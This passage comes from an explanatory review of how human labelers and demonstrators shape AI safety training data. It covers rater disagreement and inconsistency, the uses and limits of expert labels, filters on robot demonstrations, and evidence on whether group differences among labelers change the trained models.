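Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations. They added concepts for what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as asking a follow-up question, and compared each rater's rules with rules inferred from expert labels. Three patterns stood out among raters who were stricter than the experts:

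- Some marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. The instructions asked about the reply only, so these raters had misread the task.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't settle whether changing the subject was enough.
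- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, since that could encourage the user to continue. The policy did not settle this case either.

Misreading the task may be less common than this analysis suggests. Oesterling and colleagues used the ratings of all 123 people whom Aroyo and colleagues recruited, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded from their own results for poor work.

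The method also revealed differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called that unsafe, perhaps because they took it for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less called it safe.

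These examples are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers inferred each group's rules from the majority vote within the group. After Aroyo and colleagues removed the poor-quality raters, DICES had 28 millennials and 27 older raters. If 15 of the 28 millennials and 13 of the 27 older raters call a reply unsafe, the majorities disagree even though the groups differ by only about 5 percentage points. A rule with three or four conditions may also describe a single conversation rather than a general principle.

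To check that the rules were meaningful, Oesterling and colleagues took conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and measured how often the first group's unique rules explained the difference when no shared rule did. The unique rules explained many of these cases, though less often for White raters, whose unique rules often just described in different words answers that both groups judged the same way. The published measure covers the whole dataset, so rules may score well partly because they fit the labels from which the algorithm inferred them. The researchers do not claim that belonging to a group causes its members' judgments.

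Most groups also had rules that flagged replies the overall majority considered safe, so a developer who kept only the majority label would lose those objections. The method captured fewer such objections for Gen Z, women, White raters and people with a college degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their views had the most influence on the majority vote. Gen Z had that influence because the researchers ended up with so many young raters, so recruitment shaped the majority label even in a dataset designed for balance.

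What a developer should do about a gap depends on its cause. Suppose 60% of Indian raters and 40% of American raters call a chatbot's reply unsafe, but only because more of the Indian raters received instructions that left out the rule to ignore the user's words. Recruiting more Americans would lower the pool's overall unsafe rate, but adding that rule to everyone's instructions would remove the gap.

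Vague policies are harder to deal with because clarifying them can mean taking a side. If a developer decides that changing the subject is an adequate response to a racist remark, labelers will agree more, but the new wording favors the view of people who already thought so. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and a conflict of values is often blurred for this reason. Labels can become uniform without anyone changing their mind, and people who objected to such responses before may still object when they use the chatbot.

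### Answers that change

Even a labeler who understands the task may not have a settled opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave quite different answers when he asked them the same political questions at different times. Survey researchers call answers with no real opinion behind them "non-attitudes".

In *Position*, a paper on whether preference data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies, one person gave the same exchange (a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return) scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 20% of the 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

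The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to safety labeling, since people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded version.

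A person who changes their answer may still have an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants had given inconsistent scores to the same exchange. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, often because the exchange was too trivial to have an opinion about. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot and then weighed things differently the next time. For example, one participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

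DICES also provides some evidence that raters' answers are unstable. Aroyo and colleagues repeated their study of American and Indian raters after four months, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Each conversation came with 25 questions, so a rater could reach ten contradictions by changing their mind about a single conversation, but 3,199 would require changed answers on at least 128 conversations.

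If people in every group are equally inconsistent in their ratings, group differences look smaller than they are. Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of another consider an answer unsafe, but a fifth of each group picks a label at random. The recorded rates would then be 42% and 58%, so a 20-point gap would appear as 16 points. Such random labels therefore can't explain an observed gap, and correcting for them would widen it.

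Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were. This makes it less likely that a group looks different only because its members are less consistent. It also means a developer could not improve consistency by recruiting from a particular group.

However, the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters were stricter, giving scores about 13 points higher on average on the 0-to-100 harm scale than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who removed such raters as a routine quality check would end up with stricter labels, even if the demographic makeup of the pool hardly changed.

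The stricter labels are not necessarily better. A rater who gives 100 to almost every alarming prompt will look very consistent, while one who tries to separate bad prompts from worse ones has more chances to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove some who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

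Working conditions could also create a gap that looks like a difference in values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that individual moods tend to average out over many labels, but that stress can shift the average if it persists and pushes people's judgments in the same direction. The paper presents no new data to test this hypothesis. If Indian and American raters worked under different pressures, some of the gap between them might come from their working conditions rather than their country. Homan and colleagues report that all the DICES raters' wages complied with local living-wage laws, but they don't give the amounts.

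A developer could separate some of these explanations by having the same labelers label a small set of answers twice, with clearer instructions the second time. They would also label a second set twice with unchanged instructions, to show how much their labels vary anyway. If a gap between groups shrank only in the set with clearer instructions, much of it probably came from misreading or vague wording. If the gap stayed about the same in both sets, it would more likely reflect disagreement about what is safe.

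## What expertise changes

When labelers disagree or demonstrators make mistakes, a developer may hire experts instead, and labeling companies already charge more for doctors and lawyers. An expert can be someone who knows the subject, is trained in a safety policy or is skilled with a robot. Suppose a person who takes a blood thinner wants ibuprofen. A pharmacist knows whether the combination is dangerous. A labeler trained in the company's safety policy knows whether it allows a chatbot to advise this person. A skilled robot operator can demonstrate how to fetch the right bottle without dropping it.

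These forms of expertise bring in different people and correct different errors. Pharmacists have degrees and licenses, and they catch false claims about drugs. Policy-trained labelers can come from any background the company recruits from, and their training makes them apply the same rules. Practiced operators have spent many hours with a robot, which prevents clumsy recordings. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, which rewarded agreement with its researchers, was closer to a test of policy than of subject knowledge.

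### Policy-trained raters and a varied pool

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared policy-trained raters with a pool chosen for its variety. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 computer-generated images and their prompts. The images came from a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that led image generators to produce something harmful. Five policy-trained raters had already marked each image safe, unsafe or unsure.

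For the varied pool, the researchers crossed two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities to form 30 groups, such as Latine men aged 44 or over. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific and kept 637 people in total after quality checks. Each person scored about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful others might find it. Each image received about 32 responses on average.

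This pool was still limited to fluent English speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom who had at least a technical or community college education and had opted in to studies with harmful content. People who find such images most upsetting had probably not opted in, which would make the pool more lenient than the public. The quality checks gave lenient raters extra scrutiny by sending anyone who answered "not harmful" more than 35 times to manual review, though reviewers considered other evidence before discarding a person's work.

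Women gave the images an average personal harm score of 1.08, and men gave 0.85. The gap by race was wider, with Black raters averaging 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while the three age groups had almost identical averages. Both gaps more than halved when people judged how harmful others would find the images (1.33 for women and 1.24 for men, 1.35 for Black raters and 1.15 for White raters). How much the groups differ therefore depends partly on whether a developer asks labelers for their own reactions or for their guesses about other people's.

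Rastogi and colleagues also simulated pairs of small panels, one with five ratings from a single group and the other with five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latine or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panels usually passed. That is about one image in 17, so changing a panel's makeup would leave most verdicts the same.

The varied pool and the policy raters differed much more, although the researchers measured this gap differently. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of nearly the same ratings, found that on about a quarter of the images, most policy raters said safe while the varied pool said unsafe. Bias caused the most disagreement, and two automatic classifiers also tended to miss it. The policy raters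 and both classifiers all rated 68% of the bias images safe, compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers built the dataset. Every image came from someone who had submitted it as unsafe, and the researchers favored images on which the policy raters disagreed with one another or with the submitter. A majority of the five policy raters had marked about 53% of the images unsafe in the original collection, compared with 24% in DIVE. The scoring also differed, because policy raters gave a single verdict, while varied raters gave two harm scores, one for themselves and one for others, and the researchers used the higher. A varied rater who took no offense but thought others might therefore counted as seeing harm. Policy training does not always make people more lenient. In DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations,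 experts leaned more toward "unsafe" labels than the crowd did.

How closely a group matched the policy raters depended on the type of harm:

- **Bias:** Black raters came closest. They flagged more of the images that policy raters considered unsafe, and a smaller share of their flags fell on images that policy raters had passed. Gen Z and millennial raters saw bias in more of the passed images than Gen X raters did.
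- **Sexual content:** Latine raters were furthest from the policy raters and flagged the fewest of the images that policy raters considered unsafe.
- **Violence:** Gen Z raters matched the policy raters least. Black raters gave high scores most often, including to images that policy raters had passed.

The main limit of this comparison is that Rastogi and colleagues did not collect the policy raters' demographics, so DIVE can't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from background. If most of the policy raters were White men, they might have passed many of the bias images even without the training. If they were as varied as the other pool, the policy would be a more likely cause. Black raters may have agreed with the policy raters on bias because the policy reflects Black raters' concerns, or because many of the policy raters were Black. A study could separate these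 explanations by training a random half of a varied pool in the policy and having both halves rate the same images.

The researchers also tested whether a language model could imitate the groups. They told a small Gemma model to rate images from the perspective of someone in a particular group, such as a Gen X Asian woman. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of the people it imitated, at about 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. When the prompts named no group, the correlation was 0.02. The improvement may have little to do with demographics, because only the prompts that named a group explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe.

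### When specialists disagree

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) trained some hate speech classifiers on expert labels and others on amateur labels, and those trained on expert labels performed better. The meaning of such a result depends on who labeled the test posts, because classifiers trained on expert labels have an advantage if experts labeled those posts too.

Studies of individual labelers have the same problem. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) compared 109 crowdworkers' labels of sexist hate speech on Twitter with experts' labels to measure the workers' accuracy. Accuracy varied with the workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes. People with sexist attitudes may well overlook sexism, and expert labels can correct that. But this measure also counts sincere disagreement with the experts as a mistake.

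Expert ratings are also a poor standard if the experts disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. At most about 30% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers.

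These psychiatrists' ratings were sometimes far apart, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The size of the gaps matters because an intraclass correlation can be low even when raters differ only slightly, if all the answers are about equally good. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their disagreement was also systematic, so it did not come only from carelessness.

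The paper argues that neither averaging nor hiring more raters can resolve such disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to estimate the profession's average view, and a larger group would give a better estimate. But an average can hide a choice between two approaches. If half of psychiatrists want a chatbot to give a crisis number immediately, and half want it to ask first whether the user is in danger, both answers would get middling average scores. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn neither approach clearly.

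Specific criteria may do more than credentials to help raters agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) presents criteria that researchers wrote with psychologists and psychiatrists for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters who applied them reached substantial agreement, though they were apparently not specialists, since the paper leaves the use of domain experts as raters to future work. The two studies covered different conditions and used different questions, so they do not show that laypeople are more reliable than psychiatrists. Written criteria also leave the few people who write them to settle any disagreement among clinicians.

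Recruiting specialists can also introduce its own skew. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes a study that recruited board-certified American psychiatrists through flyers emailed to academic departments. These psychiatrists can recognize a harmful recommendation that most people would miss, but their patients may differ from those at a rural clinic or a hospital in Nairobi. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated answers across 1,000 conversations. Because even trusted people vary, the researchers used human responses as a reference point rather than as ground truth, which seems wise with so few experts.

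### What practice changes in a demonstration

Practice with a robot affects how well a person can demonstrate a movement, regardless of what they think the robot should be allowed to do. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that novices steering robots remotely were slower than experts, made more errors and produced less stable demonstrations.

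An older experiment examined how demonstrators' experience with robots affected the robots trained on their demonstrations. Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, recruited nine people from Georgia Tech's computer science and engineering community. Three had never interacted with a robot, three had worked with robots but never guided a robot's arm, and three had taught robots by guiding their arms. The nine participants demonstrated tasks such as closing a box and drawing an S. The researchers trained 180 models on the recordings, filmed 720 attempts by robots using those models, and had crowdworkers rate whether each robot had done the task efficiently and safely.

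Ratings rose with the demonstrators' experience, but only the difference between the least and most experienced groups was statistically significant. Crowdworkers were more likely to call the robots inefficient when the least experienced people had taught them. With only three people at each level, one unusually clumsy or skillful person could have affected the result considerably. All nine demonstrators also came from a technical community, so the study provides little evidence about how well a retired person who has never used a game controller would teach a robot.

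Vanc and colleagues studied eight people in Prague, most of them novices. About 4% of the 168 recordings were unsafe to replay because the robot could have damaged itself or the equipment. The study had no expert group, so it can't show whether experts would have made fewer unsafe recordings. Most failures came from handling errors such as slipping grips, and few came from misunderstanding the task. Recordings with much hesitation or repeated turning of the gripper were less likely to replay successfully, and people who repeated a demonstration usually did better.

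Unsafe recordings of this kind are a good reason to prefer practiced operators, because a robot that copies a weak grip may drop a hot pan. But an operator can be skilled at gripping a pan and still misjudge whether to carry it past a sleeping child.

### How quality filters can change the pool

Companies can measure some of these skills automatically. Narayanan and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a system that scores each recording on four signs of poor control:

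- jerky movement
- long periods with almost no movement
- rapid opening and closing of the gripper
- movement near the limits of the robot's range

The system sets its thresholds from experts' recordings of the same task. It also uses a vision-language model to check progress in the video, then shows the operator what to change. In a test on 100 recordings, it caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly rejected two successes.

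The researchers tried the feedback on three novices. On a task that required passing an object between a robot's hands, the operator who received feedback succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who did not. Only one person received feedback on this task, so ordinary differences in talent could explain the gap. Success also depended partly on the system's own error counts, so the operator may partly have learned to avoid what the system counts as errors.

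Another kind of filter judges demonstrations by how well a robot can copy them. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe one called Demo-SCORE. It starts with demonstrations that all completed the task and works in four steps:

1. Train a robot on all of them.
2. Let the robot try the task at several points during its training, and record which attempts succeed.
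3. Train a small classifier to predict success or failure from the robot's physical state, such as the position of its joints. To avoid relying on quirks of one set of attempts, choose the version that predicts best on attempts from a different point in training.
4. Average the predicted chance of success over each original demonstration, discard those below a threshold, and train the robot again on the rest.

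A demonstrator might successfully pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that copies the grip may drop it. Discarding such demonstrations raised the robots' success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points, so developers have a strong reason to filter them out.

The filter may also discard a good method because too few people used it. Chen and colleagues note that robots can perform poorly when they try strategies underrepresented in their training data. Suppose 90 people lift a pan with one hand, and ten people with weak wrists slide it along the counter. Sliding may be the safer method, but a robot trained on only ten examples may do it badly. The classifier would then associate sliding with failure, and the filter could remove all ten recordings. Collecting 80 more examples of sliding might have solved the problem instead.

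Filters could therefore reject a larger share of recordings from older, disabled or less practiced people than from others. This is an inference from how the filters work, and testing it would require recordings from people of known age, disability and experience. The effect could be large even if a filter keeps most of a group's recordings. If older people supply 20% of the recordings, and a filter rejects 40% of theirs but only 10% of everyone else's, they supply about 14% of what remains. The size of the effect would depend on the task and the equipment, and many older people would still pass more easily than some young novices.

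Such a filter could also change the limits a robot learns. If few people take a shortcut through a bedroom, the robot may copy the shortcut badly. The filter may then remove the one recording that would have kept the robot from wrongly learning that the bedroom is off limits.

Measures of smooth control can also penalize consideration for others. Stopping the robot to let a child pass would increase the share of the recording without movement. A camera might show the child, but a stall measure based only on movement would count the pause as hesitation. Giving people feedback instead of deleting their recordings lets them keep contributing, but it may teach everyone to move like the experts who set the thresholds. Developers could look for these effects by comparing rejection rates between groups and reviewing rejected recordings before deleting them.

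### Are expert labels more correct?

The case for expert labels is strongest when someone can check the answer without asking how people feel about it. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, a pharmacist who objects is right even if 99 other labelers see nothing wrong. Similarly, an engineer can measure the force with which a robot arm could hit someone, while people watching a video, like the crowdworkers who rated robots for Rana and colleagues, can only guess.

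Even here, experts settle only part of the limit. An engineer can estimate how often a certain force would break a bone, and should account for older people, who may be easier to injure. But whether a robot should move faster if that causes one more injury per million hours is a question about acceptable risk, and the people who live with the robot have as much claim to answer it as the engineer does.

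Mental health advice is harder to check. Whether a chatbot's reply makes a person more likely to hurt themselves is a factual question, but a psychiatrist who rates the reply never finds out what the user did next. Psychiatrists still know much more than most people about warning signs and treatment, so a layperson's guess is not as good as theirs even when they disagree with one another. Their disagreement is a reason to collect several opinions and study where they conflict.

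When a post may be offensive, experts can explain things that labelers miss, such as the meaning of a coded insult or the history behind a stereotype. The explanation may change labelers' minds, but if they still disagree about whether the post is acceptable, the expert has no measurement that would prove them wrong. A developer may have good reasons to discount sexist labelers' views on sexism, but doing so is a choice about whose judgment should count.

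Expertise matters even less for courtesy. A nurse may know that a patient needs to drink every two hours, and a skilled operator can show a robot how to carry the glass without spilling. Neither can say whether the patient wants the robot to knock before entering.

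## Does the difference reach the trained system

A group's judgments affect a chatbot's users only if those judgments change how the trained model behaves. They may not, because developers combine many people's answers and the model already has tendencies from earlier training text. The most direct test is to have different groups rate the same replies, train a separate model on each group's ratings, and compare the models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this and found small differences between the models, and larger effects from several technical choices.

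### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot replies on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The qualities included toxicity and emotional awareness, which is how well a reply recognizes and considers the user's feelings. All the prompts related to gender. The replies came from a model without safety filters. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the replies differed widely in tone.

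The groups' ratings differed modestly. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 30% chance of agreeing that a reply was toxic, an otherwise similar man would have about a 26% chance. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness. If a liberal had a 50% chance of calling a reply emotionally aware, an otherwise similar conservative would have a 56% chance. If a White participant had a 50% chance, an otherwise similar Black participant would have a 59% chance.

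Age, politics, ethnicity and country had no clear effect on toxicity ratings. Using raters who were too young might therefore have done little harm for these replies, although only 46 participants were over 60.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated the training on seven open models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the replies' toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware or not.

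Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each of these last two comparisons, GPT-4o-mini classified about five more replies per hundred as emotionally aware. The gaps appeared only in the quality that had been rated. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

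These results are good evidence that who gives the ratings can change a model, because everyone rated replies from the same collection. They are weaker evidence about the groups in general, because all seven models learned from the same participants. If the 138 Black participants happened to be unusual, all seven models would reflect that. Those participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues could have estimated the role of chance by splitting one group at random, training a model on each half and measuring how much the two models differed.

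The groups may also have differed in more than the trait used to define them. At least 178 of the 748 White participants lived in Germany, where the survey was in German. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, some of the gap between the two groups' models could come from country or language.

### Other choices that changed the model more

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected, combined and trained on ratings. In one comparison, they replaced DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

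| Choice | Less toxic option | More toxic option | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the ratings | Women | Men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points | Two points | 0.044 |
| Combining ratings | Keep every rating | Majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method, for toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | GRPO | 0.139 |

Most real pools also differ less in gender makeup than the two groups compared here. If the effect grows in proportion to the skew, replacing an evenly split pool with one that is two-thirds men would raise the toxicity score by about 0.006. An average can still hide large changes in a few replies. A difference of 0.035 could mean that every reply became slightly less toxic, or that one reply in 20 improved by 0.7 while the rest stayed the same. A change of 0.7 could be the difference between an insult and a civil answer.

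Compared with the untrained models, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, and majority voting lowered it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which majority voting suppresses. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, and it lowered toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. Two raters who both choose the middle of the scale produce the same average as two who choose opposite ends.

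A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with few raters and many options. About three raters scored each reply on a five-point scale. If all three chose different points, no answer had a majority, and Ali and colleagues picked one at random. That may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one randomly chosen rater, which lowered toxicity by 0.146.

Keeping only the replies on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by just 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, which left about 260 of the 1,761 for training. The small reduction may therefore come from a lack of data as much as from the loss of minority views.

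### Why generous raters produced lower-scoring models

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. This might be because a model trained on generous ratings has a lower standard to meet. Women rated toxicity more strictly than men, and the model trained on their ratings was less toxic, which fits the same pattern.

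Whether leniency can have this effect depends on how the researchers turned ratings into the pairs of replies that DPO learns from. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boss passed her over for promotion because of her gender. One reply is comforting, one is polite but flat, and one is dismissive. A strict rater gives them 4, 2 and 1 for emotional awareness, and a lenient rater gives them 5, 4 and 2.

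If the researchers pair replies by rank, both raters produce identical pairs, so leniency makes no difference. But if the researchers accept every reply rated 4 or above and reject the rest, the lenient rater's scores lead them to accept the flat reply along with the comforting one. The model then learns that both are better than the dismissive reply, but only the strict rater's data would teach it that comfort is better than flat politeness.

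According to the paper's supplement, participants rated the accepted reply in each pair higher than the rejected one. This sounds like ranking, which would rule out the simplest version of the leniency explanation. However, the supplement does not specify how the researchers matched the replies, whether the same person rated both replies in a pair, or how ties were handled. If the researchers dropped ties, a group that gave high marks to most replies would have supplied fewer useful pairs, so its leniency could still have weakened the training.

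If leniency is not the cause, the groups probably ranked the replies differently, and GPT-4o-mini's ranking was closer to that of liberal and White participants. For example, one group might consider practical advice the most caring reply to the woman who lost her promotion, while another might prefer sympathy. If GPT-4o-mini also rates sympathy higher, it would give the first group's model a low score for offering the advice that group wanted.

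Ali and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with those of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. Random grading errors would mostly cancel out in a comparison between two models, but a consistent bias toward one group's idea of emotional awareness could produce gaps of this size by affecting only about one reply in 20. Having Black and White participants rate replies from both models would show whether each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings. To test the leniency explanation, the researchers could check how often the two groups chose different replies from the same pair.

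These results may also not carry over to commercial chatbots. The seven models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All had been modified or trained to refuse less, which makes changes in toxicity easier to see. A chatbot that already refuses most toxic requests would have less room to change, whoever rated its replies. The prompts covered only gender, a subject on which women and men might be especially likely to differ.

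### From a small tilt to a strong preference

Training can also amplify a preference that labelers share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by signing each answer in a set of comparisons with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated labelers then chose between answers. They were built to prefer one kind of name, on average strongly enough to choose it about 73% of the time when two answers were equally good. A model that used both kinds of name equally often before DPO used the favored kind with a probability of 0.96 afterward.

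The mathematics of DPO explains how this can happen. Let *c* be the labelers' shared preference, measured as the logarithm of the odds that they choose the favored answer. Let β be a setting that determines how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, with lower values allowing more change. If training fits the labels perfectly, it multiplies the model's odds of giving the favored answer by

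e^(*c*/β)

A small skew in the labels does not guarantee a small effect on the model. Suppose the public is evenly split between two answers, but a skewed pool prefers one of them 55% of the time. Then *c* is about 0.2. With β set to 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that began by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the favored one 88% of the time. The five-point error in the pool would become a 38-point change in the model. The real change could be much smaller, because training usually stops before it fits the labels perfectly and must also fit many other comparisons.

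Ferrara and colleagues prove that a single model can learn the preference its labelers share, but not how each labeler differs from it, because the model is given no information about whose judgment to follow. If half the labelers like formal answers and half like casual ones equally strongly, the two preferences cancel. If two-thirds like formal answers, the model learns to answer formally, even for users who prefer casual answers.

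Researchers also cannot tell from the labels whether a shared preference is a bias. If all the labelers favored formal English, they would produce the same data as if formality really made the answers better. Ferrara and colleagues' corrected version of DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift they had deliberately introduced, but someone first had to specify which attribute should not count and how often the model should show it.

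The researchers invented the planted preferences, so the experiment provides no evidence that demographic groups hold them. Ferrara and colleagues also used comparisons from 227 real labelers, who tended to favor longer answers and formatting such as headings and lists. Models trained on these comparisons with DPO learned both preferences. This shows that real labelers' shared preferences can reach a model, but not that a different mix of ages or nationalities would have changed those preferences.

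### Whose opinions early models matched

Before anyone trained separate models on different groups' ratings, researchers looked for signs of labelers' influence in the opinions of finished models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American pollster. They compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

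The score is 1 when a model's probabilities match a group's answers exactly and 0 when they are as far apart as possible. The table compares a base model, trained only on internet text, with a later model also trained on human feedback.

| Group | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI feedback-trained (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base model (j1-grande) | AI21 feedback-trained (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
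| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's later model matched liberals better than conservatives and high-income people better than low-income people. But it matched all four groups less well than the base model did, with the smallest declines for liberals and high-income people. AI21's later model changed in the same direction by much less, and it still matched low-income people better than high-income people. Learning from human feedback therefore does not always produce the shift seen at OpenAI.

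Part of the drop comes from how confidently OpenAI's later model answered. On most questions, it gave one option a probability above 99%, and it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. Such certainty lowers the score even when the model picks the most popular answer. If 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no, a model that gives yes a 99% probability scores 0.61, while a model that gives each answer 50% scores 0.90.

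Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups that best matched OpenAI's feedback-trained models resemble the InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young and well educated. The models matched Americans aged 65 or older poorly, and no one that age answered the InstructGPT labeler survey. That poor match isn't clear evidence that the labelers' views reached the models, because the base models also matched older Americans poorly, before any labeler had rated their answers.

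The resemblance is also weaker than it appears. Many of the InstructGPT labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while the Pew surveys covered only people in the United States. An educated 28-year-old in Dhaka may not share the politics of an educated 28-year-old in Boston. Santurkar and colleagues warn that their results do not show who the labelers were, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models.

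Other parts of the training could have produced the same shift even with different labelers. If training makes a model more accurate about climate change, its answers to survey questions on the subject will move toward those of Americans who accept the scientific evidence, whatever the labelers' politics. A written rule against denigrating protected groups could also change a model's answers about immigration or gay marriage. Recruiting more conservative labelers might not reduce either effect much if they followed the same instructions.

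The shift also varied by subject. OpenAI's two latest models in the study matched conservatives better on some topics, including religion. Labelers who were liberal on every subject would not obviously explain this, though real people's opinions do not always follow party lines.

### What a model brings from pretraining

Before a model learns from labels, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

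Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma scored words about relationships, such as "love", relatively higher. In one pair, the same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, yet the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". The labelers could not have caused that difference, because both models learned from the same labels.

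Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma models before reward-model training. They also trained their own reward models, using the same data and settings for each base model, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of preference data. They report that the difference was surprisingly durable. A developer who recruits a perfectly representative pool of annotators can therefore still get a reward model whose values depend partly on its base model.

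Labelers may still have an effect. Christian and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed the base model, while Ali and colleagues changed the labelers and repeated the comparison on seven base models. Both found differences. But one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are weak evidence about when a chatbot should refuse. To measure whether labelers or base models matter more for safety, researchers would need to train several base models on several groups' labels and test them all on the same dangerous or offensive requests.

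*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a study of seven open reward models, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of demographic group. Elle compared the models with participants in PRISM, the collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732, for a reward model from Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF project, to 0.930.

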